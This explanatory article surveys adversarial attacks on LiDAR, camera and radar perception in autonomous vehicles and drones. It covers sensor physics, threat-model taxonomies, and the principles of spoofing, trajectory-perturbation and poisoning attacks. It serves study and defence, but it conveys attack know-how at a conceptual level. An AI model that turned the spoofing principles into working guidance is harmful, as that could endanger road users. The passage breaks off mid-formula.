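# Attacks on spatial perception in autonomous vehicles and drones: why LiDAR, cameras and radar can be misled, and how the attacks are classified

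## What LiDAR, cameras and radar measure, and what is computed from them

Autonomous vehicles and drones depend on spatial perception, which means estimating from sensor data what objects are present, where they are, and where the vehicle itself is. Most use some combination of three sensors. LiDAR (light detection and ranging) times reflected laser light, cameras record images, and radar sends out radio waves and analyses the echoes. An attack on spatial perception makes the estimates wrong by deliberately changing the data, objects in the scene, or the signals that reach a sensor.

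A LiDAR measures a delay, a camera a pattern of brightness and a radar a frequency. Software then computes objects and distances from these quantities, such as a car 20 metres ahead, partly with simple formulas and partly with neural networks. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), divides sensors into passive ones such as cameras, which measure energy already present in the surroundings, and active ones such as LiDAR and radar, which emit energy and measure what returns. An active sensor works in any light, but its electronics must separate its own echo from the other signals it receives.

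### LiDAR: timing a pulse of light

A typical automotive LiDAR emits a laser pulse lasting a few nanoseconds and times the reflection. The light covers the distance twice, so

R = cτ / 2

where R is the distance to the surface, c the speed of light (about 300 million metres per second) and τ the delay. A reflection that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the pulse left comes from a surface 30 metres away. One nanosecond of timing error shifts the result by 15 centimetres.

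In the most common LiDAR design, according to Guo (2025) in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, a detector converts incoming light into a voltage, and a circuit records when that voltage crosses a threshold. Reflected sunlight also produces a fluctuating voltage, so the threshold must be well above this noise. Guo sets it at five times the noise's standard deviation. With a listening window of 4 microseconds and a weak echo that crosses the threshold only half the time, the laser pulse then causes 99.977% of triggers. This calculation assumes that sunlight is the only other source of triggers. The basic circuit records when enough light arrived but does not identify its source. Guo notes that a rarer design, which modulates the laser's frequency, is immune to background light and to most interference from other devices.

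Each LiDAR measurement gives one distance in one known direction. Scanning across the field of view produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points each marking a place that reflected light back. Gammelli and colleagues point out that, unlike the pixels of an image, these points have no natural order, vary in number from scan to scan, and are dense in some places and sparse in others. Most of the space contains no points.

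### Cameras: projection and stereo

A camera flattens the scene. In the standard pinhole model, a point at sideways position X, height Y and depth Z lands on the image at

x = fX / Z and y = fY / Z

where f is the focal length, which engineers usually express in pixels. With f = 1,400 pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres covers 126 pixels from head to foot. A figure twice as tall at twice the distance covers the same 126 pixels, so one image alone does not fix depth.

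A second camera supplies the missing measurement. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, two cameras side by side and facing the same way, with the images warped so that any point in the scene appears on the same row in both. Its horizontal position differs between the two, and this shift, in pixels, is the disparity d. Depth follows from

Z = fB / d

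where B is the distance between the cameras. *UE5-Forest* (2026), a synthetic dataset for forestry drones, models a small stereo camera with f = 1,400 pixels and B = 6.3 centimetres. A branch 2 metres away then has a disparity of 44.1 pixels. By the same formula, a tree at 20 metres has a disparity of only 4.41.

Calculating depth from stereo images is simple once the software has matched the right pixels. Errors come from the matching, and Gammelli and colleagues list the usual causes: one camera's view of a point may be blocked, a repeating pattern has several equally good matches, and a blank wall has nothing to match.

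### Radar: turning distance into frequency

Automotive radar mostly uses frequency-modulated continuous waves (FMCW). The transmitter sends a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency climbs steadily. While the chirp travels to an object and back, the transmitter's frequency keeps climbing, so the echo returns at a lower frequency than the one then going out. The receiver mixes the two signals and extracts the difference, known as the beat frequency. *Perception Through 2D-MIMO FMCW Automotive Radar Under Adverse Weather* (2021) gives it as the round-trip delay multiplied by the chirp's slope S:

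f_beat = 2RS / c

The simulated radar in *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array Using FMCW Radar* (2025) sweeps 150 megahertz in 10 microseconds, a slope of 15 megahertz per microsecond. The echo from an object 50 metres away arrives after a third of a microsecond, which produces a beat frequency of 5 megahertz.

Radar also uses the phase of the signal, meaning its position within the wave cycle, to measure an object's speed and direction. The change in phase from one chirp to the next gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar, and the difference in phase between neighbouring antennas gives its direction. Michalczyk (2025) derives both in *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation*, a doctoral thesis on small drones. Small, cheap radars measure distance and speed much more precisely than direction.

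4D radar measures height as well as distance, bearing and speed. Its processor must decide which parts of the signal come from objects. The common method compares each cell of the radar's output with the average of the cells around it and keeps only those that exceed that average by a set factor, so a rise in the surrounding noise can hide a weak target. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* that this step discards anything below the threshold before any neural network receives the data. The resulting point clouds are sparser than LiDAR's and describe shapes less completely, but radar reaches further, measures speed directly and copes better with bad weather. Signals that bounce off several surfaces or come from other transmitters can add false points to the cloud or remove real ones.

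### What the software computes

The measurements feed a handful of standard tasks, and attack studies nearly always target one of them.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Point-cloud classification | Points from a single object | The object's class |
| 3D object detection | A full LiDAR or radar scan, camera images, or both | A box for each object, with position, size, heading, class and confidence |
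| Object tracking | Detections from successive frames | A path and a lasting identity for each object |
| Monocular depth estimation | One image | A depth for every pixel |
| Stereo depth estimation | Two images from side-by-side cameras | A disparity, and so a depth, for every pixel |
| Pose estimation | An image or point cloud, often with a map or object model | Position and orientation of a sensor, vehicle or object |
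| Odometry | Successive measurements from a moving vehicle | The vehicle's motion since it started |
| SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) | The same, usually over a longer run | A map, and the vehicle's pose in it |
| NeRF and 3D Gaussian splatting | Photographs with known or estimated camera poses | A scene model that renders new viewpoints |
| Sensor fusion | Data or detections from several sensors | One combined estimate |

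Classification is the simplest of these, and its best-known network, PointNet, can handle points that have no order. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, PointNet passes every point separately through the same small network, which computes a long list of numerical features for it. For each feature, PointNet then keeps only the largest value found at any point, which is the same whatever order the points arrive in. Together these values describe the whole object, and a final stage uses them to assign its class. A successor, PointNet++, applies the procedure to small neighbourhoods first and so captures local shape.

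To find objects in a whole street scene, many detectors divide the space around the vehicle into small cubes or vertical columns, summarise the points in each, and search the resulting grid. The tracker then links the detected boxes between frames. It typically confirms a new object only after several consistent detections, and it keeps a known object through a short gap in detections. An error that lasts one frame may therefore disappear at this stage, but one that persists becomes a track with a velocity.

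Monocular depth estimation uses a single view, so a network must infer depth from patterns it learned in training. According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), the latest general-purpose models train on tens of millions of images. Some predict only relative depth (which things are nearer, and in what proportion), while others predict metric depth, in metres, which is harder. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent metric designs on 4,406 images of everyday scenes, some with and some without the camera's true focal length. They counted an image as a failure when fewer than half of its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The lowest failure rate was 7.7%. In 78.8% of all failures, the shape of the scene was right and only its overall scale was wrong.

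Judging an attack on a depth model requires a baseline of errors like these, which occur without an attacker. The baseline must come from the same kind of scene as the attack. One model in the same study, for example, failed on 5.5% of images in a mixed indoor and outdoor set but on only 0.3% of images from KITTI, a driving dataset.

Odometry adds up many small estimates of motion, so their errors slowly accumulate, which is called drift. Drones commonly pair a camera with an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a chip that senses acceleration and rotation, because the IMU is fast but drifts quickly and the camera can correct it. Michalczyk replaces the camera with radar, which still works in smoke, fog and darkness. SLAM also keeps a map. When the vehicle returns to a mapped place, the software recognises it and corrects the whole path, a step called loop closure. A false recognition at this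 step would distort the map.

Neural radiance fields (NeRF) and 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) are newer ways of storing a scene. A NeRF is a network trained on photographs of a scene to render it from other viewpoints. 3DGS renders those views from many small translucent blobs instead, and is much faster. Both began as graphics methods, and *From Fields to Splats* (2025) surveys their move into localisation. An early system, iNeRF, recovered a camera's pose from a single image by adjusting an assumed pose until the rendered view matched the photograph. Later systems build the scene model and estimate the camera's pose together, which makes them a form of SLAM.

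Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), describe early and late sensor fusion. Early fusion projects LiDAR points onto the camera image and gives a network the combined data. It needs precise calibration between the sensors. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor, then pairs the bounding boxes that overlap by more than a set amount. It is easier to build, but it depends on the rule that settles disagreements between the detectors, and Khan and colleagues argue that attackers can target this rule.

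### The common test data

ModelNet40, one of three datasets that recur throughout the attack literature, contains 12,311 computer-drawn 3D models in 40 categories, such as chairs, aeroplanes and cars. Researchers sample points from the models' surfaces to make clean, complete point clouds of single objects. A real LiDAR records only the sides of an object that face it, along with the road and everything else in range, so results on ModelNet40 apply to classifiers and are weak evidence of what would happen in traffic.

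KITTI was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, from a car with stereo cameras, a rotating LiDAR and a satellite positioning system, but no radar. It includes 3D boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and separate benchmarks for stereo, depth and odometry. nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR, with labelled boxes twice a second, so it is the natural choice for work on tracking and fusion. All three datasets are fixed recordings or models. An attack tested on them can change what the software computes, but no vehicle brakes or swerves in response, and the software's output does not affect the next frame.

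### From estimates to movement

A vehicle uses these estimates to decide how to move. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another survey, describes the architecture that cars, ground robots and drones share. Perception detects the surrounding objects, and localisation estimates the vehicle's own position. Prediction estimates where moving objects will go, planning chooses a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, braking or motor commands. Each stage largely uses the previous stage's output without checking it. A false obstacle can therefore cause real braking, but only if fusion, tracking and planning don't filter it out.

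Cars and drones implement this architecture differently. A car must know which lane it is in, so it combines data from several sensors and compares them with a detailed stored map. It also tracks other road users and predicts where they will go. A drone usually flies where no such map exists, so it relies more on odometry, builds a local picture of obstacles and keeps adjusting its path. Weight and power limit what it can carry. Michalczyk's drones, for example, flew with a consumer-grade radar and a computer the size of a credit card.

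Time also matters more in the air. A car can brake and stand still, whereas a multirotor drone must correct its balance continuously. According to Zhang and colleagues, the innermost control loop of PX4, a widely used flight-control program, runs 400 times a second. The stages above it run far more slowly. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a four-rotor drone detects objects 30 times a second, plans 10 times a second and updates its 3D map twice a second. A wrong entry in that map would affect about five successive plans before the next update could remove it.

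Some newer systems replace most of these stages with one network that maps sensor data directly to actions. Zhang and colleagues do not analyze these designs, so their conclusions about how errors spread apply to modular systems.

### Perturbations, corruptions and attacks as optimisation

A perturbation is any change to the data or the scene, deliberate or not, that alters what the system computes. Perturbations without an attacker, such as fog, glare and sensor noise, are usually called corruptions. An adversarial attack is a perturbation designed to cause an error. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "adversarial attack" more narrowly, for misleading inputs, and lists separately backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in a model, and sensor attacks, such as spoofing and jamming.

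Corruption tests and attacks differ partly in how they choose changes to the input. A corruption test samples changes that might occur naturally and reports how the system performs on them. RoboDepth, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, tested 42 depth models on 18 corruptions. An attacker searches for the worst change available, so a model that does well on the sampled changes may still fail on the one the attacker finds.

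Most designed attacks are versions of one problem: find the smallest allowed change that makes the output wrong. Write x for the original data, δ for the change, F for the system and y for the correct output. The attacker then solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to E(F(x + δ), y) ≥ t and x + δ ∈ A

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, E measures the error in the output, t is the error at which the attack counts as a success, and A is the set of inputs that the attacker can produce.

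In the earlier stereo camera example, the true depth is 20 metres and the disparity is 4.41 pixels. Suppose the attack succeeds if the depth error is at least 5 metres. To make the object appear at 15 metres, the disparity must rise to 5.88 pixels, a change of 1.47. To make it appear at 25 metres, the disparity must fall to 3.53 pixels, a change of 0.88. The second change is smaller, so it is the solution. When a neural network replaces Z = fB/d, the attacker cannot calculate the answer directly and instead approaches it in repeated small steps, each in a direction that increases the error.

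Many studies turn the problem round. They fix a limit ε on the size of the change and look for the largest error within it:

maximise E(F(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ A

The symbols for the error and the size of the change stand for different things in different studies. The error may be a wrong label for a classifier, a missing or invented box for a detector, the average error over a region for a depth model, or the distance between the true and estimated positions at the end of a run for odometry. The size of the change may be the largest alteration to any pixel, the distance that points move, the number of points added, or the area of a printed pattern. Two attacks with the same reported success rate may therefore differ greatly in the changes they make and the errors they cause.

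In a digital attack, which edits the data inside a computer, the set A can contain almost any input. In a physical attack, it contains only what a real object or signal could cause a sensor to record. A physical object must also mislead the system from many distances and angles, so designers usually maximise the average error over a range of simulated views instead of the error in one frame. The search method depends on the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker can calculate the best direction for each step from the model's parameters, which a black-box attacker doesn't have.

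Spoofing may not require a search. If light crosses the detector's threshold 133 nanoseconds after a pulse, the LiDAR formula gives a point 20 metres away, whether the light came from a surface or from someone else's laser.

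## How attacks are sorted, and the assumption behind each category

A false LiDAR point 20 metres ahead of a car can come from a laser at the roadside or from a program that edits a recorded scan. The object detector receives the same data either way, but the two attackers need very different things. Researchers describe the difference with a threat model, which states what they assume an attacker knows, can change and wants. The main categories of attack come from two of these assumptions. The first is access, which ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the target model, to black-box, where the attacker knows nothing about its internals. The second is the domain, which is digital if the attacker changes data inside a computer and physical if the attacker changes something in the world that a real sensor then records.

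Most overviews of the field are surveys, which sort published attacks into categories like these and count them. The counts are good evidence of what researchers have studied, but not of what attackers do or how dangerous an attack is, since a category can contain many published attacks simply because its experiments are cheap.

### Access to the model

White-box attacks assume access to the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, which few real attackers would have. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, researchers assume this access mainly to test a system against the worst case. A successful white-box attack therefore proves that a harmful input exists, but does not show that someone without the parameters could find it.

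Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, but definitions differ on which attackers qualify. Khan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters. NIST also includes an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data. That attacker could count as white-box under Khan and colleagues' definition of white-box, which doesn't mention training data.

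"Black-box" covers three different situations. One is the transfer attack, in which the attacker designs a change to the input using another model, which they know fully, then uses it against the target. The attacker needs a similar model and similar data, but doesn't need to interact with the target beforehand. The attack works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. NIST cites several studies in which separately trained models learned partly overlapping decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible inputs where the output switches from one class to another.

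In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and observes the outputs. NIST separates score-based attacks, where the model returns its confidence, from decision-based ones, where it returns only a label. Scores are more useful because they shift slightly with every small change to the input, which shows the attacker how to change it next. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that figure comes from attacks on classifiers that return results immediately. Outsiders can't submit images to a car, so the attacker would need a copy of the vehicle or its software, or would have to watch how the vehicle reacts to hundreds of variants of the same object.

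Other black-box attacks involve no model. Li and colleagues describe one by Ikram and others that duplicates textured areas in a scene so that a visual SLAM system mistakes one place for another. The attacker only needs to know that such systems recognise places by their appearance.

The three approaches can also overlap, for instance when an attacker uses the target model's outputs to train a substitute model and then transfers an attack from it. The label "black-box" is therefore a poor guide to how difficult an attack is. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary users. That is true of an online image service, but for a vehicle it depends on the kind of black-box attack.

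A vehicle also contains much more than one model. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 21 studies that tested whether an attack made a whole vehicle fail, for example by crashing or leaving its lane. They recorded the attacker's knowledge of the model separately from knowledge of the rest of the system. The most common combination was white-box for the model and black-box for the system, meaning the attacker has the detector's parameters but doesn't know how the vehicle uses its detections. The reviewers consider this combination unrealistic unless the model has leaked or the attacker owns a close substitute. Only four studies treated the model as a black box.

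The review by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also offers a rare measurement of how reliable such labels are. At least two assessors categorised each study independently, filling 228 cells of a spreadsheet. They disagreed on the category in roughly 20 cells and only on the wording in roughly 80. The attacker's knowledge initially caused the most disagreement. According to the review, many papers never state their threat model, so the assessors often had to infer it from the description of the algorithm. A "white-box" label in a survey table may therefore be such an inference.

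### Digital and physical

The distinction between digital and physical attacks is a later addition. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, a review of 237 works, note that most classical taxonomies sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge and timing and largely omit location. They attribute this to the field's early focus on image classifiers and fixed datasets. They also stress that location is independent of knowledge, so a physical attack can be white-box or black-box.

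In the literal sense, a digital attack requires access to the data. The attacker might install malware between the sensor and the model, corrupt a software update, or send false data over a link between vehicles. Many digital studies don't assume such access. Researchers edit a file from a public dataset because this is the easiest way to learn how a model responds. Only a study's threat model shows whether "digital" describes a threat or a method of testing.

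In a physical attack that uses an object or printed pattern, the attacker must place it in the sensor's view but can then leave. A physical attack that uses a signal requires a transmitter, usually with a line of sight to the sensor, and a person or device to operate it while the vehicle is within range.

A simulated physical attack falls between the two. Researchers test it in software but use only changes that could be made in the physical world. NIST calls an attack "physically realizable" if someone could feasibly carry it out in the physical world, so a study may use the term without any physical test.

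| Category | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|
| White-box | The target model's parameters |
| Black-box, by transfer | A similar model, and similar data on which to design the attack |
| Black-box, by queries | A target that accepts chosen inputs, and a view of its outputs |
| Black-box, without a model | Knowledge of how the sensor or a standard method works |
| Digital | A way to alter the data going into the model, or the data used to build it |
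| Physical, by object or pattern | A place for it within the sensor's view |
| Physical, by signal | A transmitter, usually a line of sight, and time near the vehicle |

### Goal, entry point, timing and duration

Two attacks in the same cell can still differ in almost everything that matters to a defender, so most taxonomies add further axes.

One way to sort attacks is by goal. Khan and colleagues list five goals: hiding an object, making a false one appear, causing a particular wrong label, causing any wrong label, and shifting an object's box away from its true position. They define most of these in terms of traffic signs, and the list fits spatial errors less well. For example, their table lists two attacks on visual SLAM as hiding attacks, although SLAM estimates the vehicle's own pose. Goals for attacks on depth, pose and SLAM are clearer when stated as numbers, such as a depth error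 of five metres or a drift of two metres over a run.

An attacker may also want to delay the system's output. NIST calls this an availability attack, as opposed to an integrity attack, which makes the output wrong. SlowTrack, an attack reviewed by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, makes a camera system produce so many false bounding boxes that detection and tracking take longer.

Attacks can also be sorted by where the attacker intervenes. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish attacks from outside the vehicle, attacks that alter the model's input from inside during use, and attacks from inside during training. They place 20 of their 21 studies in these categories. Twelve involve outside attacks, ten through the surroundings and two by interfering with a sensor. Six involve altering the input during use and three involve tampering with training, with one study counted in both groups.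 An outside attacker needs the fewest permissions, while someone who tampers with training needs unauthorised access to the developer's computers or help from an employee.

Attacks can be sorted by when they occur. Poisoning alters the data used to build a model or a scene representation, while other attacks target a finished model. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, and NIST describes them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The two stages may also fall in different domains. Khan and colleagues cite a lane-detection study in which the attacker poisons the training data, and an ordinary traffic cone on the road later triggers the error. Mapping makes the distinction even less clear, because a pattern on a wall changes the scene but may also affect later journeys once a vehicle has built a map that includes it.

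Surveys rarely record how long an attack's effect must last. A single altered input is enough to make a classifier fail, but a false object has to persist until the tracker confirms it.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an attack meets this requirement. Suppose a pattern fools a detector in 80% of frames, and the tracker needs five false detections in a row. If frames were independent, the pattern would succeed in all five frames of a given run 33% of the time. If it instead worked in every frame of 80% of approaches and in no frame of the others, that chance would be 80%. Khan and colleagues found that studies concentrate on immediate effects, and found none on perception that degrades gradually.

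### The two-by-two table

In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li and colleagues sort 28 attacks on spatial perception along the two main axes. The counts by cell and by target are as follows.

| | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 9: four on 3D object detectors, two on trackers, one each on LiDAR SLAM, NeRF and 3DGS | 8: five on 3D object detectors, one each on depth estimation, pose estimation and visual SLAM |
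| Black-box | 4: two on trackers, one each on a 3D object detector and NeRF | 7: two on 3D object detectors, two on SLAM, one each on stereo depth, a camera system and trajectory prediction |

Object detectors account for 12 of the table's 28 entries. The table has no grey-box row, so attacks with partial knowledge have to go in one of the others. It also has no column for when an attack takes place. Poison-Splat, a poisoning attack on availability, corrupts the data used to build a 3DGS scene, which increases the memory and computing time needed. The table lists it as white-box digital, in the same cell as attacks that alter the input to a trained detector. Three backdoor attacks on LiDAR systems are in a separate table.

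None of the 28 attacks targets a point-cloud classifier. Researchers have attacked such classifiers, and Li and colleagues list four defences for them, but the way they selected studies left these attacks out. The number of attacks in a cell is therefore not a reliable measure of danger.

### Entries that fit more than one cell

The hardest entry to place is FLAT, which Li and colleagues list as white-box digital. Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, begin with the fact that a LiDAR needs time to complete a sweep. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with a LiDAR that sweeps 20 times a second moves 1.5 metres during each sweep, which distorts the point cloud. Software corrects the distortion using the vehicle's estimated path. The corrected cloud P is therefore a function of two things,

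P = f(T, L)

where T is the estimated trajectory and L the raw LiDAR data. An error in T moves the points even if L is perfectly accurate. FLAT searches for a small change to T that makes the detector fail on the resulting cloud.

Li, Wen and colleagues present this as a physical threat. Vehicles estimate their path partly from satellite positioning such as GPS, which attackers can spoof without breaking into the software. The researchers expect a vehicle to detect and reject offsets of several metres, because it also uses inertial sensors and other localisation methods, so they consider offsets of tens of centimetres.

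Their experiments, however, use recordings from the nuScenes dataset, whose publishers had already corrected the motion distortion. The researchers therefore added simulated distortion and then corrected it with an altered trajectory. The search for that trajectory follows the detector's gradients, the directions in which its error grows fastest, so the attacker needs the detector's parameters. The search also uses L, the victim's own LiDAR data. The researchers argue that one trajectory change can serve for many sweeps, which would reduce the need for live data. Even so, the attacker would have to control the estimated path precisely within a 50-millisecond sweep, although other sensors also contribute to that estimate.

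The test can thus fairly be called "digital" and the proposed attack route "physical". Khan and colleagues list what appears to be the same study under signal spoofing, with satellite positioning as the medium. The most precise description is a white-box simulated physical attack, although tests on recordings can show that the detector fails when the trajectory is wrong, but not that a false positioning signal could produce the required trajectory.

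Li and colleagues classify SpotAttack as a black-box physical attack. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates, to choose non-reflective spots that mislead a LiDAR detector. But they list its test environment as a MATLAB simulator, so it too is a simulated physical attack.

Of the 15 physical entries, three list a simulator as a test environment, seven list only existing datasets, and five include real-world or specially collected data. The column is incomplete, though. Its entry for ICSL, an infrared attack, lists two datasets, but Khan and colleagues also record real-world test conditions for it. When an attack is labelled "physical", it is best to check how the researchers tested it.

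The four entries in the black-box digital cell are classified even less reliably. One, by Wang and others, is a benchmark that tests NeRF systems on corrupted images. Corruptions have no attacker, so the benchmark measures ordinary robustness, and the terms "black-box" and "white-box" do not apply. Another, by Hau and others, concerns making a sensor record false points in place of an object's genuine ones, which is a physical route, tested on KITTI. The other two are attacks on trackers, and one of them, TAPG, works by transfer. TAN, another attack on trackers, also aims to transfer between models, but Li and colleagues classify it as white-box. Both labels can be right, because a transfer attack is white-box for the model it was designed on and black-box for its target.

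### Radar and the meaning of "black-box"

Li and colleagues place radar under motion perception, with satellite positioning, inertial sensors and ultrasonic rangefinders, rather than in the two-by-two table. They sort attacks on all of these into spoofing, which sends a sensor a false signal that it accepts as genuine, and jamming, which overwhelms its signal with interference. All six radar entries in the motion-perception table are spoofing attacks. Three transmit radio signals, and three use objects or surfaces that change how radio waves reflect. The two jamming entries concern ultrasonic and inertial sensors. The motion-perception table does not include the attacker's knowledge.

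When radar researchers use the terms "white-box" and "black-box", they may be referring to what the attacker knows about the radar's waveform rather than about a neural network. The distance formula for FMCW radar includes the slope of the chirp, so an attacker who wants a false object to appear at a chosen distance has to know or measure that slope. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, describes black-box methods as those that rely less on the target radar's parameters. Its example is MadRadar, which estimates an unknown radar's settings from that radar's transmissions.

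*Who is in Control?* (2020), a study of radar spoofing, assumes that the attacker knows the type of radar and therefore its waveform, including the slope and the number of chirps in a frame. The attacker has no access to the radar's hardware or software and doesn't need to know the perception algorithm. The attack is therefore black-box with respect to the model but close to white-box with respect to the waveform, so either label alone would be misleading.

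The ambiguity also affects conclusions about the whole field. Khan and colleagues report that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar depend on white-box assumptions. But four of the seven black-box physical attacks in Li and colleagues' table target LiDAR systems. The surveys cover different studies, but they also apply the terms differently. For example, Tu and others designed an object for the roof of a car. Li and colleagues classify this attack as white-box, while Khan and colleagues classify it as grey-box.

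### Other ways of sorting

The larger taxonomies divide the same field along different lines.

| Taxonomy | Coverage | Access | Domain or entry point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 28 attacks on spatial perception, within a wider survey | White-box or black-box | Digital or physical |
| Khan and colleagues | 48 studies of road vehicles | White-, grey- or black-box | Physical world or sensor |
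| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | 21 studies of whole-vehicle failure | Separate labels for model and system | Outside, inside during use, inside during training |
| NIST | Machine learning in general | White-, grey- or black-box | No separate axis |

Khan and colleagues classify attacks along seven dimensions: the type of sensor, the stage of processing attacked, the goal, the attacker's knowledge, the attack surface, the test environment, and whether the study's authors propose sensor fusion as a defence. Separating the attack surface from the test environment solves the problem SpotAttack poses, because an attack on a physical surface can be tested in simulation. However, their surface categories don't match "physical" and "digital". "Physical world" covers objects and surroundings, while "sensor" covers interference by laser, sound, radio or electromagnetic waves, which Li and colleagues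 would generally call physical.

They also divide the field into 20 attack methods, grouped by three media (patches, three-dimensional objects and signal spoofers) and six classes. Two methods count as distinct if they differ in medium, in the module they target or in the physical principle they exploit. A study may fall under several methods, and they do not present the 20 as complete. The boundaries are loose in practice. For example, they assign one study of reflective objects to methods 1, 14 and 20 in the text, but only to method 12 in the summary table. The list is a useful catalogue of what researchers have tried, but its total depends heavily on how finely one divides similar attacks.

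Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues start from an attack's consequences. They define a system-level attack as one that manipulates the vehicle's environment so that the vehicle violates its functional or safety requirements, though they also include malware attacks and attacks on training data. They exclude studies that tested an attack only on a dataset and studies of sensor interference that involved no neural network. Their 12 categories include the driving scenario an attack needs, such as an intersection or a traffic jam, and the failure that results. The taxonomy provides little evidence about drones, because only three of the 21 studies cover them and the other 18 cover cars.

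NIST's vocabulary is the most general and the least specific to vehicles. It lists six capabilities an attacker may have: control over the training data, its labels, the model, the test data or the source code, and the ability to send queries. This separates what an attacker can do from what an attacker knows, while the term "black-box" often covers both. The vocabulary fits sensors less well, because NIST classes LiDAR as image data, although a point cloud has no pixel grid and the usual physical attack on a LiDAR interferes with the timing of light.

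Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, avoid the problem of single cells by giving each physical attack several labels along four dimensions.

### Questions for placing a new attack

A reader can place most new attacks by answering these questions from the study itself, before looking at the label its authors chose:

1. Is there an attacker, or does the study test corruptions such as fog and noise?
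2. What does the attacker have to know about the model, and what about the sensor and the rest of the vehicle?
3. If the authors call the attack black-box, does it use a similar model, the target's outputs, or no model at all?
4. Where would the change enter in a real attack, and where did the researchers make it?
5. What must the attacker have at that moment: a way into the data, an object in view, or a transmitter near the vehicle?
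6. Which output has to be wrong, by how much, and will any error do?
7. Does the change affect a finished system or the data used to build it, and for how many frames must the effect last?

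## Theory: why small changes in the data can produce large spatial errors

Large spatial errors can come from the physics of the sensor, which records a signal but not its origin. They can also come from the geometry, when different scenes would produce the same data, or from the learned model, whose output may depend heavily on a small part of its input. All three causes also produce errors in ordinary use, without an attacker.

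### Physics: a false echo reads as a distant object

A LiDAR computes distance from delay alone, so any extra delay Δ becomes extra distance:

R′ = c(τ + Δ) / 2 = R + cΔ / 2

An extra 100 nanoseconds in an echo's measured travel time adds 15 metres to the calculated distance, which moves a point from 20 metres to 35. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) write in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* that any light in the receive window is indistinguishable from a legitimate echo. In practice, the light must have a wavelength that the LiDAR detects.

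The ambiguity remains in the point cloud, where injected points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026). Software that receives only the points must look for other evidence, such as an object that casts no shadow in the cloud or one that appears suddenly between scans. False light can also hide the real echo among many false ones, so that the sensor doesn't record the real point. Later software may detect that something is wrong, but it can't recover the missing measurement.

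A device that reacts to a LiDAR pulse can only create false points at its own distance or farther. If it is 50 metres away, its light reaches the sensor at least 333 nanoseconds after the pulse left, which corresponds to a measured distance of 50 metres or more. To create a nearer point, the device must transmit before the pulse reaches it, which requires predicting the pulse's timing. Random pulse timing makes this harder.

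In pulse fingerprinting, the LiDAR sends pairs of pulses with a random interval between them and accepts only echoes with the same interval. A dense train of false pulses defeats this check because some of its pairs match by chance. Nonaka and colleagues therefore also vary the relative strength of the two pulses. Distance and surface colour weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio of their strengths stays the same as long as the receiver doesn't saturate. In an indoor test, the method preserved 73% of measurements under attack, compared with none without it, although the researchers applied the strength check afterwards to recorded data. They note that an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require a different defence.

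Radar has a similar weakness. Komissarov and Wool (2021) explain in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* that the receiver expects a delayed copy of its own chirp. With the slope of 15 megahertz per microsecond used earlier, an object at 50 metres gives a beat frequency of 5 megahertz. A matching chirp that arrives 100 nanoseconds later gives 6.5 megahertz, which corresponds to 65 metres. The false signal travels only one way, so it can easily be stronger than a real echo.

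Speed offers less protection than one might expect. The radar calculates it from the change in phase Δφ between chirps,

v = λΔφ / (4πT)

where λ is the wavelength and T the chirp duration. Phase and delay are independent properties of the incoming signal. A false echo can therefore show a distance that shrinks at exactly the rate its speed implies, and a check that compares the two will find nothing wrong.

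### Physics: signals that a sensor was not built to measure

False echoes are the kind of signal that the sensor was designed to receive. Other attacks use signals that it should ignore. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, provide a framework for these. An ideal sensor produces an output y = f(x), where x is the quantity to be measured. A real one produces

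y = f′(x) + g(z)

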